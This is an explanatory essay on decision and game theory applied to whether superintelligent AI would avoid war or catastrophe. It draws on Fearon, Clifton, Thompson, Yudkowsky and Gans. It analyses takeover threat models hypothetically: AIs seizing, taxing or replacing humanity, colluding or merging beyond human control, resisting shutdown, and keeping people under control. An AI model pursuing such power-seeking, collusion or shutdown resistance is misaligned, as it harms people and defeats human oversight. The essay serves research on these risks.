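# Would superintelligent agents be rational enough to avoid catastrophic choices?

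## The question and the ideas it depends on

Most of the tools for working out whether superintelligent agents would be rational enough to avoid catastrophic choices come from decision theory and game theory. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be sure what will happen. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. A superintelligence is an agent that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. For instance, it could plan a war better than any general and negotiate better than any diplomat.

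Optimists argue that war is wasteful because it destroys things the winner could have used, so an agent clever enough to win a war should be able to find a better option. Sceptics reply that flawless reasoning can still end in ruin, and that an agent might want something whose pursuit is ruinous for everyone else. The two sides often misunderstand each other because one may be thinking of harm to the agent and the other of harm to everyone else.

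### Catastrophic for whom

A choice is catastrophic when it leads to mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable destruction. This definition doesn't specify who bears the loss, so people often confuse two questions. One is whether a superintelligent agent would avoid what is catastrophic by its own standards, such as its own destruction or a war that destroys most of the resources it wanted. The other is whether it would avoid what is catastrophic for people.

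An agent could act in its own interest and still kill everyone. If it wanted to cover all the land on Earth with solar panels and succeeded, it would have made no mistake by its own standards, but people would die because they would have no land left to grow food.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton makes a similar distinction about one kind of catastrophe, conflict involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Clifton claims that capable agents may fail to avoid conflict that harms them, and that conflict that harms people may not harm the agents. If either claim is true, ruinous conflict remains possible. The claims don't cover every danger to people, though, because an agent strong enough to take what it wants may never have to fight anyone.

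### What "rational" means

In this debate, "rational" has a narrow meaning. A rational agent is an expected utility maximiser, which means it picks the act with the highest expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent likes it) by the outcome's probability given the act, and adds up the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

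If the three numbers were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. This walker would leave the umbrella at home and get soaked, the worst of the three outcomes, six times in ten without making any error. So a disaster by an agent's own standards doesn't prove that the agent was irrational, because it may have lost a gamble that was worth taking by its own preferences.

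The definition also puts no limit on what an agent may want, whether selfish or generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this kind of theory "a minimal account of rationality", because it sets aside the question of which values are appropriate. The agent with the solar panels therefore counts as rational. Some people will say that a being which kills billions for electricity has failed to reason properly. They may be right in some richer sense of "reason", but that is a claim about which goals intelligence leads to, and it needs its own argument.

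Even the thin account has critics. Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (the choice of good means to given ends). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot easily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### Equilibrium and costly conflict

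When several agents are choosing, the best act for one depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Everyone driving on the left is one example and everyone driving on the right is another, since a lone driver who switched sides would crash.

An equilibrium is stable in this sense but need not be good. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. Two neighbours who spend more on lawyers than their disputed strip of land is worth have had a costly conflict, because both would have preferred to split the strip and keep the money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider test for agents whose interests partly overlap. It counts any outcome as conflict if someone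 could have gained without anyone else losing, which includes overfishing as well as war.

The parties' own preferences determine whether a conflict is costly, so a costly conflict can be petty, and a catastrophe can happen without one. If two superintelligences divided the planet between them by treaty and left no room for people, there would be no conflict between the two under either definition.

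There are also odd cases in which no outcome exists that all the fighters would prefer to fighting. Clifton's examples are pure spite, where an agent acts as though its aim were to minimise another's utility, and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks the pure forms are quite unlikely and worries more about milder ones. For example, an agent with a little spite sees the enemy's losses as partly making up for its own, so there are fewer settlements it would prefer to war.

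### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard demonstration that rational agents can end up in a damaging conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each cares far more about their own freedom than about the other's.

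Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the game these payoffs, with Tanya's first in each pair:

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Tanya defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same holds for him. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

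The argument is awkward for the optimist because it requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A superintelligent Tanya would reach the same answer sooner. Even a perfect forecast of Cinque's move wouldn't help her, because defecting is the better reply to either move.

A binding contract would help, if the two could sign one. Repeated play can also help. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect every time. The mathematician John Nash pointed out that the result didn't show defection to be irrational in a game played once. He also saw that when play continues indefinitely, the threat to defect forever after a single betrayal can sustain cooperation. That threat is weakest when the stakes are highest, because if defecting means a first strike that destroys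 the other side, there is no later round in which to punish it.

Some decision theorists think cooperating can be rational even in a single round if the players are sufficiently alike. Hammond and colleagues describe the reasoning: my opponent thinks as I do and will probably make the same choice, so I should cooperate. Suppose an agent believes the other will match its move with probability q. With Baumann's numbers, cooperating then has an expected value of 3q and defecting has an expected value of q + 4(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above two thirds.

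Decision theorists disagree about whether that sum is a legitimate way to calculate expected utility. Evidential decision theorists let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what the other agent will do. Causal decision theorists count only what the choice causes, so they still favor defecting. The dispute matters more in practice for AI than for people, because two AI agents may well be instances of the same model.

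Cooperation can still be bad for outsiders. Tanya and Cinque robbed a bank, and their best joint outcome is that both get light sentences. Hammond and colleagues list collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation between AI systems, as a danger in its own right.

Rational agents may not reach an equilibrium, and the usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. In Baumann's version they get 3 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does; if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will swerve. Driving straight on is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and swerving is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so both drive on and crash. Each maximised expected utility on a belief that was reasonable enough beforehand but turned out to be wrong. Better forecasting should make such crashes rarer, but it is difficult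 because each driver must predict someone who is also trying to predict them.

### Three settings

How much of this applies depends on how powerful the agent is relative to those it faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. With the rock, you need only think about its weight, the slope and your foot. A person may see the kick coming and dodge it or hit back, so you have to think about what they expect you to do. If an agent were so far ahead that nobody could resist it, its dealings with humanity would be closer to the case of the rock. Its goals would matter most, and human counter-moves would matter little. That is less true of an agent still on its way to dominance, which has to reckon with people who might switch it off.

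The logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken applies in full when several powerful agents face each other. Hammond and colleagues, who write about this setting, note that developers can easily copy a trained system and so spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances. They also argue that aligning each agent with its own user or owner isn't enough to prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. Greater ability doesn't guarantee peace either. They observe that adults can often stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. People might be parties to such a conflict or simply live where it happens.

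Clifton suggests that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another's inner workings or design successors that reliably keep promises. If so, they may not be much better than humans at making peace. Some might be able to build a more transparent successor but lack the time, because stopping to do it could put them fatally behind a rival that doesn't stop. If powerful AI arrives gradually, agents of roughly human power will come first. Proofs about ideal reasoners apply only loosely to these agents, and experiments with today's systems are most relevant to them.

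### The main positions

The most optimistic view is that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because there is always some settlement that every party prefers to fighting. The set of such settlements is called the bargaining range. A related view is that a superintelligence that didn't care about people would still gain more by trading with them than by destroying them. Other optimists expect intelligence to lead to sensible goals. Their opponents defend the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

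Among the sceptics, Clifton builds on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational states go to war because they hide information about their strength or resolve and because nobody can enforce their promises. Other sceptics think competition will reward whoever moves fastest and takes the least care. Some worry about commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done, and the resulting commitments clash. Some doubt that very capable systems will behave like consistent maximisers. Others accept that they will, but point out that a perfectly consistent agent may still stake everything on a gamble.

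## The argument that rational agents always have a better option than war

The boldest statement of the optimistic view is a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post from June 2017, a commenter wrote that "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war". The commenter argued that war wastes resources, and that two agents fight only when they disagree about who would win, so at least one of them holds a false belief that is about to hurt it. On this view, rational agents would agree on the war's probable outcome and divide the resources in that proportion.

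Someone objected that the argument was like saying rational agents never defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma as long as they can talk. A defender replied that by "sufficiently rational" they meant close to a mathematical ideal, and that such an agent should be able to precommit, meaning bind itself in advance to a course of action.

That is a stronger notion of rationality than expected utility maximisation. Tanya and Cinque both maximised expected utility and still defected, because neither could sign a contract. The defenders answer that a notion of rationality doesn't deserve the name if it predictably leaves agents worse off. They may be right, but then whether a superintelligence would be "sufficiently rational" is partly a question of engineering, because it depends on whether the agent can make promises others can rely on.

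The claim doesn't require the agents to want the same things. A commenter under *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that economic models don't generally predict war just because two parties have different utility functions. In simple economic models, people have entirely separate aims and still trade.

### The bargaining range

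*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) puts the idea into mathematical form. It argues that a side that expects to gain from a war would gain even more from a deal that gave it the same result without the costs. Most scholars had thought that many wars were easy to explain because each side expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose, but Fearon objected that this doesn't explain why the two sides didn't make such a deal.

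Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and A loses 10 and B loses 15 from the fighting itself, whoever wins. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Both are better off with any split that gives A more than 50 and leaves B more than 25, which means any split that gives A between 50 and 75. If they settle on 62 for A and 38 for B, A is 12 better off than it would expect to be after a war, and B is 13 better off.

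In general, let the whole prize be worth 1, let p be the probability that A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of fighting. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer a deal that gives A a share x whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, which doesn't depend on p, so the range is equally wide whichever side is stronger, except where it is cut off because neither side can get more than the whole prize. More destructive weapons widen the range by raising these costs, which is encouraging if superintelligences would have such weapons.

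A deal inside the range can still be very unequal. If A were certain to win, B could keep at most 10 of the 100, because A would lose 10 by fighting for all of it.

Caution widens the range further. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share, so that the first half of the territory matters more to it than the second. A 60% chance of everything is then worth 0.6 to A, the same as a certain 36% of the territory, since √0.36 = 0.6. B's 40% chance is worth the same to it as a certain 16%. Even if fighting did neither side any harm, both would prefer any split that gave A between 36% and 84%. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that likes gambling. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

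The LessWrong commenter blamed war on disagreement about who would win, and in Fearon's model a large enough disagreement does remove the range of deals both sides would accept. In the example, A demands at least 100 times its estimate of its chances of winning, minus 10, and B demands at least 100 times its estimate, minus 15. If A thinks it has a 70% chance and B thinks it has a 50% chance, they can still make a deal, because their minimum demands are 60 and 35, which total less than 100. The range disappears only when their estimates add up to 125% or more.

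Ideal reasoners can disagree about the war only if one side has information that the other lacks. Fearon cites the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Robert Aumann later proved that rational agents who start from the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about a probability. If B learns that A is confident, B should consider that A may know something B doesn't.

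### What superintelligences could do that states can't

Fearon's two causes of war are hidden information, which can keep parties from finding a good deal even when a range of them exists, and unenforceable promises, which can keep them from trusting one. The optimists' best reply is that both are practical obstacles that software might be able to remove.

The first problem is sharing information. A general can't let enemy inspectors read their mind, and wouldn't want to, because the inspectors would also see the war plans. Clifton describes how AGIs might get around this by making copies of themselves that inspect one another and report only what the originals need to strike a bargain. In the LessWrong thread, someone suggests that two AIs could first bind themselves to accept the result of a war, then fight it in simulation or in 1% of the universe.

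Two AIs might find promises easier to keep if they merged. The same thread describes how they could do this. They bargain over the design of a joint successor, build it in a place that both can monitor, transfer their resources to it bit by bit, and then shut themselves down. The proposer claims that the process can be designed so that any cheating helps the other side. A sceptic replies that the last step is a weak point, since one AI might fail to shut down. The answer is that an AI could devise a very secure process without people having to design it. Hoffman's *Should Effective Altruism be at war with North Korea?* describes a simpler bargain in which the stronger AI adopts part of the weaker one's utility function and the weaker one concedes, as long as they can establish trust.

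One suggestion in the thread is that the successor would maximize a weighted sum of the two AIs' utility functions, with the weights set by bargaining. An AI that could destroy half of what the other cares about would get a larger weight without destroying anything.

If each side's utility rises in proportion to its resources, a successor that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities will give everything to the side with the larger weight, which the other side would never have agreed to. With the square-root utilities used earlier, both sides get a share, and weights in the ratio 4 to 3 produce a split of 64 to 36. Clifton's version avoids the problem whatever the utilities, because the successor's goal is to carry out the treaty.

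A merger could be good for the AIs and bad for people. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post that expects AIs to merge much more easily than people can cooperate, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. The post argues that agents who can merge won't need laws among themselves, so people can't count on those laws for protection. It also raises the concern that an AI which lets people shut it down or change it couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a big advantage, this useful safety feature would put the AIs that have it at a disadvantage.

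### What conditional commitments can achieve

Agents that want to stay separate could use conditional commitments, which are binding promises to act in a certain way if the other party is bound in a certain way. A shop makes a similar promise when it offers to match any competitor's price. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1956 and credits Howard with the first study of conditional commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in 1971.

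Such promises can be circular. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, never on the action that results from it.

Their example is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards tough ones. Each lawyer knows the other's type. With Baumann's numbers, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 3 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets 1, because the other lawyer turns aggressive too. So neither wants to switch, and they cooperate even though they play the game only once.

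Kalai and colleagues prove that this works for any game with two players and a finite number of moves, not just for divorce. For each such game, there is a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its security level. A player's security level is what it could still get if the other did everything possible to hold it down. Nobody has to commit, because each player can also play the original game as it stands. They also outline an extension to more players, in which the others jointly punish any player who deviates.

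The proof covers prizes that the players can't split. In one of the paper's games, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. The best fair outcome is a coin toss for the 10, which is worth 5 to each player on average, but someone or something has to toss the coin.

In the proof, each player submits a proposed lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the proposals match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole number from the total (so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3), and use the result to pick the winner. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is, so neither player can rig it. If the proposals differ, both devices play the fallback, which in this game is to fight. A player who backs out therefore gets at most 2 instead of an expected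 5. If the players tossed separate coins, they would sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, and on equal terms each could expect at most 3.125.

The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but not that rational agents will reach one. Fighting is also an equilibrium. In the divorce, if both spouses have tough lawyers, neither gains by switching alone. Kalai and colleagues compare choosing an equilibrium to a sale in a real estate office with many contracts lying around, where the sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand would usually be enough to agree on one. The host of the podcast AXRP (2023) complained that game theory has little to offer on how players reach an equilibrium. His guest Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, said that he thinks explicitly about the problem of choosing between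 equilibria.

The theorem also assumes that both players know the whole game, including the payoffs, which rules out secrets about strength or resolve. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), by Forges, extends it to players with secrets, but only for outcomes in which no player could gain by lying about their secrets. This excludes many peace deals, because a weak country could gain by pretending to be strong to get better terms.

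*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) removes this restriction by letting agents prove their secrets selectively, to those who have made the right commitments. It gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. The first doesn't know how strong the second's army is. It thinks the army is probably weak, so it makes a low offer. If the army is in fact strong, the second country refuses and they fight.

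If strength were the only secret, proof alone would solve the problem. A strong country would invite inspectors, and the first country would conclude that any country that refused was weak. But if the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could then attack, a strong country would rather fight than let them in. With a conditional commitment, it can admit inspectors only if the first country has bound itself to make an offer that matches the army's strength and not to attack the weak point, so war is no longer the better choice for either country.

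The general result is that the players can reach, in equilibrium, any possible outcome that gives each of them, whatever its secret, at least what it could expect if the others were punishing it. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing. The conditions are demanding, because the players must share the same prior beliefs about what the secrets might be, be unable to fake a disclosure, and have a randomising device that they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an upper limit on what agents could achieve, and said in 2022 that systems at the time lacked these abilities.

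### Programs that read each other

Software may be the most natural way to build these devices. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code. One such program is "if the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects, so neither has a reason to switch.

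In the original game, defecting was better because Tanya's choice had no effect on Cinque's. Here each player's choice of program affects what the other program does.

But this program is so strict that two developers who had the same idea but named a variable differently would end up with mutual defection. Oesterheld designed a less strict program, which DiGiovanni and Clifton build on. It cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

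When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. This eventually ends because each program has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation, and cooperation then passes back up the chain. If the chance is 1%, the chain is about a hundred steps long on average. Against a program that always defects, the tolerant program cooperates 1% of the time, so the defector averages 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

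### Agents who reason alike

A separate claim, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, is that agents who reason alike should cooperate even without a contract or a view of each other's code. If two instances of one AI model took the places of Tanya and Cinque, they would very likely make the same choice, so an evidential decision theorist would compare only mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, with mutual defection, worth 1.

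A causal decision theorist rejects the comparison because the other instance's choice doesn't depend causally on mine. On this view, I should give the other instance some fixed probability r of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3r, and defecting is worth 4r + 1(1 − r) = 3r + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever r is, even when I'm sure that the other instance reasons as I do.

Evidential theorists consider it a serious flaw in causal decision theory that two causal reasoners get 1 each when two evidential reasoners would get 3 each. Causal theorists reply that each evidential reasoner could have gotten 4 by defecting, since the other was cooperating. A third view is that a single procedure is running in two places, so there is only one decision, and the procedure should pick the output that works best in both.

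Some of the disagreement disappears when the agents can inspect each other's reasoning. A causal decision theorist has no objection to submitting Tennenholtz's program, since choosing it causes the other side to cooperate. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Kosoy proposes a generalisation of superrationality to all games and suggests that transparent causal reasoners with a limited ability to modify themselves would arrive at it. Kosoy presents the approach as promising but unfinished.

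Even for an evidential theorist, similarity gives less protection as betrayal gets worse. With Baumann's payoffs, cooperating is better when the chance of a match, q, is above two thirds. Suppose instead that a successful first strike is worth 10 to the attacker and −10 to the victim, with the other payoffs unchanged. Cooperating is then worth 3q − 10(1 − q) and defecting is worth q + 10(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%. Two instances of the same model might be that alike, but a superintelligence and a human government almost certainly aren't, so this kind of cooperation gives people very little protection.

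### What the argument assumes

Fearon's derivation requires a prize that the parties can divide. He thinks they usually can, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for instance. The parties can also hold a lottery for a prize that can't be split, and Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts that way. But the loser of a lottery may then prefer to fight. In Clifton's example, two countries draw lots for a holy site, and the loser has no reason to concede unless something binds it to the result. Powell (2006) argues more generally that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

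The argument also assumes that fighting itself harms each side, though strictly only the combined harm has to be greater than zero. If one side enjoys fighting more than the other suffers from it, there is no settlement that both prefer to war. The model also treats each side as a single agent that bears its own losses. One participant in the LessWrong thread doubts that superintelligences would have to be single agents in this sense. If the part of a system that chooses war gets the spoils while other parts take the losses, the part that chooses can gain from war.

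Other agents must be able to check what an agent discloses. For a neural network, proving one fact might mean revealing all of its parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton note that this could expose weaknesses for others to exploit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also says that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Participants in the LessWrong thread add that an agent could show false code, although it would be harder to fool someone who had watched the agent being built. Clifton suspects that some limits may remain however intelligent the agents are. For example, the only way to find out how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

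The argument depends most on binding promises, since lotteries, mergers and conditional disclosure all fail without them. It isn't obvious that intelligence brings the ability to make such promises, and being better at making them isn't always good. Clifton warns that commitments can conflict no matter how credible they are, and that agents whose threats are more believable may make more threats.

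## The argument that a superintelligence would trade with people rather than destroy them

Two superintelligences might keep the peace because each could hurt the other. People may be unable to hurt a superintelligence, so optimists need another reason why it would spare them. Their main argument is that an agent that wants resources may get more of them by leaving people alive to produce things.

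*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models this idea. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, grants the pessimists several of their strongest assumptions. The superintelligence gives human welfare no weight, wants as many resources as it can get, and in most versions of the model is far stronger than people. For example, it might want to make as many paperclips as possible and need zinc that people own, which it can either buy or steal. Thompson weakens people's position step by step and works out what the agent would do each time.

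### Trade, theft and taxation

Thompson starts with an agent that governments can still punish. The model uses letters for the payoffs. As an example, suppose buying the zinc is worth 20 to the agent, and stealing it is worth 100, or −50 if the government takes the zinc back and cuts the agent's electricity.

People also lose something by punishing the agent. If they would lose 100 by letting a theft go and 40 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the agent buys the zinc. If they would lose 150 by punishing it, they are better off putting up with the theft. The agent can foresee this, so it steals.

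Now suppose the agent is too strong to punish but has rivals with territories of their own. If it takes everything, people will leave permanently for a rival that takes less. It may do better to "skim", taking little enough each year that people would rather stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The agent has this reason to skim only if some rival takes less and people can get there.

A monopolist has no such rivals, and people can't leave. But if it takes everything they produce this year, they will have little reason to produce much next year, so it may prefer to tax them. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in how much the country produces. The agent might commit to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted the limit would produce more for it to tax.

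In the bleakest version, the agent has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many rivals threaten its control of the territory. It would empty any full warehouse it found, so people make only as much zinc as they need themselves. If the agent wants more, it has to pay in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has made. Suppose the zinc is worth 20 to the agent on delivery and looking elsewhere is worth 15 now. The agent pays in advance if it values the later zinc at at least 75% of what it would be worth today. A less patient agent ignores people, who survive at subsistence level.

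This last version, which Thompson adapts from a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, is the least convincing of the four. An agent that could take everything could also take back its payment when it collected the zinc, but the model ends before the agent could do so. The model also leaves out the possibility that the agent forces people to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only when people can't credibly punish the agent, they have nowhere to flee, and the agent is short-sighted.

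### How patient the agent must be

An agent's discount factor, δ, measures its patience. It is the value today of one unit received next year, so an agent with a δ of 0.9 values 100 units next year as much as 90 units now.

Suppose the monopolist can take 100 once, after which people produce nothing for it, or take 30 every year for ever. The yearly 30 is worth

30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ),

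which is more than 100 whenever δ is above 0.7. This is a low bar. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 would demand about 43% interest a year on a loan. At 0.95, the yearly 30 is worth 600, so taking 100 once would be a serious mistake.

In general, let S be what the agent gets from theft in the first year, T what it gets each year from taxing, and s what it gets each year after a theft. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

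δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With 100, 30 and 0, this gives 0.7. If the agent could still collect 10 a year after the theft, the threshold would rise to 70/90, or about 0.78.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But an agent that could live forever may still doubt that it will stay in control. Suppose it cares equally about every year but sees a 40% chance each year of losing control of people, either to a rival or because it is shut down. Its effective discount factor is then 0.6, which makes the yearly 30 worth only 75 in total today, so it takes the 100.

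Some researchers have suggested making AIs short-sighted so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted agent that became powerful anyway would have more reason to take everything at once.

### Whether people would have anything to trade

The main objection is that the agent might not need people. Suppose it could earn 50 a year by using the same land, energy and minerals to run machines. No degree of patience would then protect people, because 50 a year is worth more than 30 a year at any discount factor. With s = 50, the threshold in Thompson's formula is (100 − 30) / (100 − 50) = 1.4, which is impossible to reach because a discount factor is always below 1. Thompson's result depends on the assumption that the agent gets less a year after a theft than it could get by taxing.

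Patience can even make things worse for people. Suppose that clearing people away and building machines to replace them costs an agent 200 up front, net of what it seizes, and that the machines bring in 20 a year more than taxing people did. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values that extra income at 100, so it keeps taxing people. A more patient agent, with a factor of 0.95, values it at 400, so it replaces them.

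Thompson's defense is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power might be more useful for interstellar engineering, so it could leave making zinc to people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known pessimists about superintelligence. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries before arguing that it won't save anyone. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra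 buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both countries end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes both countries go on existing. It shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that trading is better than conquest. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land could have been worth more to the Europeans than the trade. Comparative advantage also didn't keep horses from being sent to glue factories after cars arrived, because a horse's work can be worth less than its hay.

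Freedonia's own workers could make Sylvania's 45 hotdogs in 27 hours. If Freedonia had workers to spare, it would gain more by taking Sylvania's land than by trading. A superintelligence could probably copy itself as many times as its hardware allowed, so it would be more likely to run short of energy and materials than of workers. People also use energy and materials, so they would be competitors as well as possible trading partners.

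Some optimists say the solar system is so big that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with Earth. Yudkowsky replies that Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. If an agent surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth, it would give up the same share of the light as Bernard Arnault would of his $170 billion by giving away $77. The loss would be tiny, but the agent would still need a reason to accept it. For trade to provide that reason, people would have to use the sunlight to make something the agent valued more than whatever it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

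*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people won't lose their work to machines as horses did, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs. They can specialise in different work and become more productive as AIs multiply. The post concedes that higher wages aren't guaranteed. It also predicts that people will control the wealth AIs create, but they might not if the AIs were too strong for people to punish.

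Another difficulty is that people may not earn enough to eat, even though comparative advantage guarantees them something to do. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the same forum, makes this point and notes that the number of horses has fallen. If a day's work is worth $5 to an AI and a day's food costs $8, people will starve despite having a comparative advantage.

The case for trade is strongest while an AI still depends on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. It weakens as machines take over this work.

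### Gans's case for self-restraint

Other arguments for restraint don't require people to be productive. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, the economist Joshua Gans assumes that superintelligence will arrive and asks why it would bother to kill anyone. He points out that killing everyone may not be easy, and that people would be more of a threat in a war than if left alone. Most resources are also away from Earth. A patient agent that didn't yet know what it might need on Earth would keep its options open instead of wrecking the planet.

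Suppose there is a one in ten chance that people will turn out to be worth 1,000 to the agent, and that it loses 20 by waiting a year to find out. Waiting is the better choice, because a tenth of 1,000 is 100, which is more than 20. But there is a nine in ten chance that the agent will learn it doesn't need people, and then it will no longer have this reason to spare them. The agent might also need only a small captive population to keep the option of using people later. Gans himself says that the agent might use "some other control mechanisms" on people, though he thinks they probably wouldn't notice.

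Gans adds that mosquitoes still exist because people know the drawbacks of wiping out lesser species. But someone in *Comparative advantage and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, observes that people are getting close to being able to kill every mosquito and may do it. That person thinks people hold back mainly because they are fond of nature, and that a superintelligence wouldn't have any such fondness for people.

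Gans also argues that a superintelligence would have its own problem controlling AI. To seize everything, it might have to delegate the work to other AIs or upgrade itself, and the new systems might then compete with it. It might therefore stop improving itself, or at least slow down until it had solved the problem. Gans made a version of this argument in a 2018 paper about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and he concludes that people will probably have some time to respond.

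This is a good reason for an early system to be careful, but Thompson deliberately considers the harder case of an agent strong enough to control its subagents. An agent that couldn't trust its successors might also attack people with the abilities it already had.

### Whether misaligned AIs would compromise

An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want from it. In April 2024, Matthew Barnett argued in the comments on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that misaligned AIs would usually compromise with people. He expects them to do better by trading, negotiating and acquiring resources lawfully, because trying to take over the world is risky and destructive.

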